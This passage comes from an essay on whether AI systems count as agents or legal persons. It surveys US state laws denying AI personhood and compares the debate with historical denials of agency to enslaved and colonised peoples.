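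The comparison between companies and AI agents is imperfect. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that penalties on a company ultimately work through people, who fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. An AI agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them. A court might therefore influence it by cutting these off, but nobody knows how well that would work.

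The accountability argument is also most convincing when applied to legal personhood. If a company could give its riskiest work to an AI "person" with no assets, the victims might have nobody to sue who could pay compensation. A legislature can prevent this without taking a view about agency, either by refusing to recognise such persons or by making the company liable anyway.

Four American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed its law in 2022, and it also covers animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the Utah law as forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Tennessee had also passed a ban by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers.

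Some of these measures had little to do with AI at first. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes how voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river, and how a state legislator responded with a bill that denied legal status to a list of nonhuman things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. As of June 2026, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, was challenging Utah's law in court.

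Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that a proposed Ohio law would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that humans differ from any synthetic intelligence because they bear the image of God. He also wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". That second concern doesn't depend on his theology or his party. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democrat in Kentucky is proposing a similar law that would prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

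In November 2026 Claggett, who chairs the Ohio House committee that handles AI, said that none of its AI bills was ready for a vote, though the deadline was in mid-December. Lawmakers had also proposed fining developers whose chatbots encourage self-harm, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Claggett replied that the developers were not the problem, because "it's a bot acting". He may have meant that developers cannot foresee what happens to a system several generations after they built it, but his remark still moves attention from a company to a machine. He was also sponsoring a bill to ensure that no machine is a person, so denying machines legal personhood evidently does not stop people from blaming them.

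Utah's law stipulates how government bodies will treat AI systems, and legislators did not have to discover anything about AI to write it. It resembles the United States Supreme Court's 1893 ruling that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties. Botanists went on classing tomatoes as fruit, and neither side was mistaken. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Those laws do not rest on a claim that embryos act, so neither state can be using the capacity to act as its test of personhood.

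Missouri's *HB 1746* would classify AI systems as non-sentient "for all purposes under State law". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an online essay by critics of such bills, objects that declaring AI not to be conscious doesn't change the facts. A law declaring chess programs to be agents wouldn't change them either, so neither the theologian nor the chess player can win their argument by citing a statute.

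### People whose agency others denied

Hooker is more worried about the opposite mistake. He notes that people have at various times refused to regard humans of another race or religion as moral agents, even though those humans plainly acted for reasons. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves ran away because of a disease he called drapetomania, although they had an obvious reason to escape.

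Yet slave states also put slaves on trial for their crimes, which makes sense only if slaves are agents. In 1788 James Madison wrote that a law that punishes a slave for violence treats him as a "moral person" and not merely as property. Slaveholders could therefore punish slaves as agents while denying their agency when the slaves wanted freedom.

The chess player may think that this history discredits every criterion except hers. Several slave states made it a crime to teach slaves to write, partly because a slave who could write could forge a pass. The legislators were predicting what people would do if they wanted to be free and knew how to get past a patrol. If they had accepted the predictive criterion and applied it honestly, they would have had to admit that slaves were agents.

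But the theologian's criterion would have given the right answer too. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were truly human, could understand the Christian faith and must not lose their liberty. When the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda later argued that they were natural slaves, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied partly by describing their cities, laws and crafts. Las Casas kept the doctrine of the rational soul and argued that his opponents were wrong about who reasons. Many who made that mistake profited from it. The biologist's criterion could not have excluded anyone, since every living human maintains itself.

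This history is a reason not to draw lines within humanity by race or creed, which have no bearing on whether someone acts. It doesn't refute every non-predictive criterion, but it does give us a reason to distrust criteria that nobody can check, because someone who says that a group lacks the right kind of soul can go on saying it whatever the group does. Las Casas could appeal to what people had built and organised because his opponents also accepted such things as evidence of reason. A theologian who decides in advance that nothing a machine does could count as evidence rules out the kind of evidence that others used to correct the earlier mistake. He then has to rely entirely on an argument such as Aquinas's, or on revelation.

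Hooker applies the lesson to machines. He imagines asking a household robot why it has not done the dishes. It answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. If we choose to deal with the robot in this way, and its reasons continue to explain what it does, Hooker thinks we must regard it as an agent to be consistent. He may be right, but the history of slavery adds little support, because slaves were like their owners in every respect that could matter to agency, whereas the robot differs from us in its origin, its materials and perhaps in whether anything matters to it.

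The predictive criterion could also exclude some human beings, as Dennett allowed. A woman with severe dementia might become too unpredictable to count as an agent. The theologian would say she has the same soul as before. The chess player would need another reason why we must treat her well, such as her continued ability to suffer.
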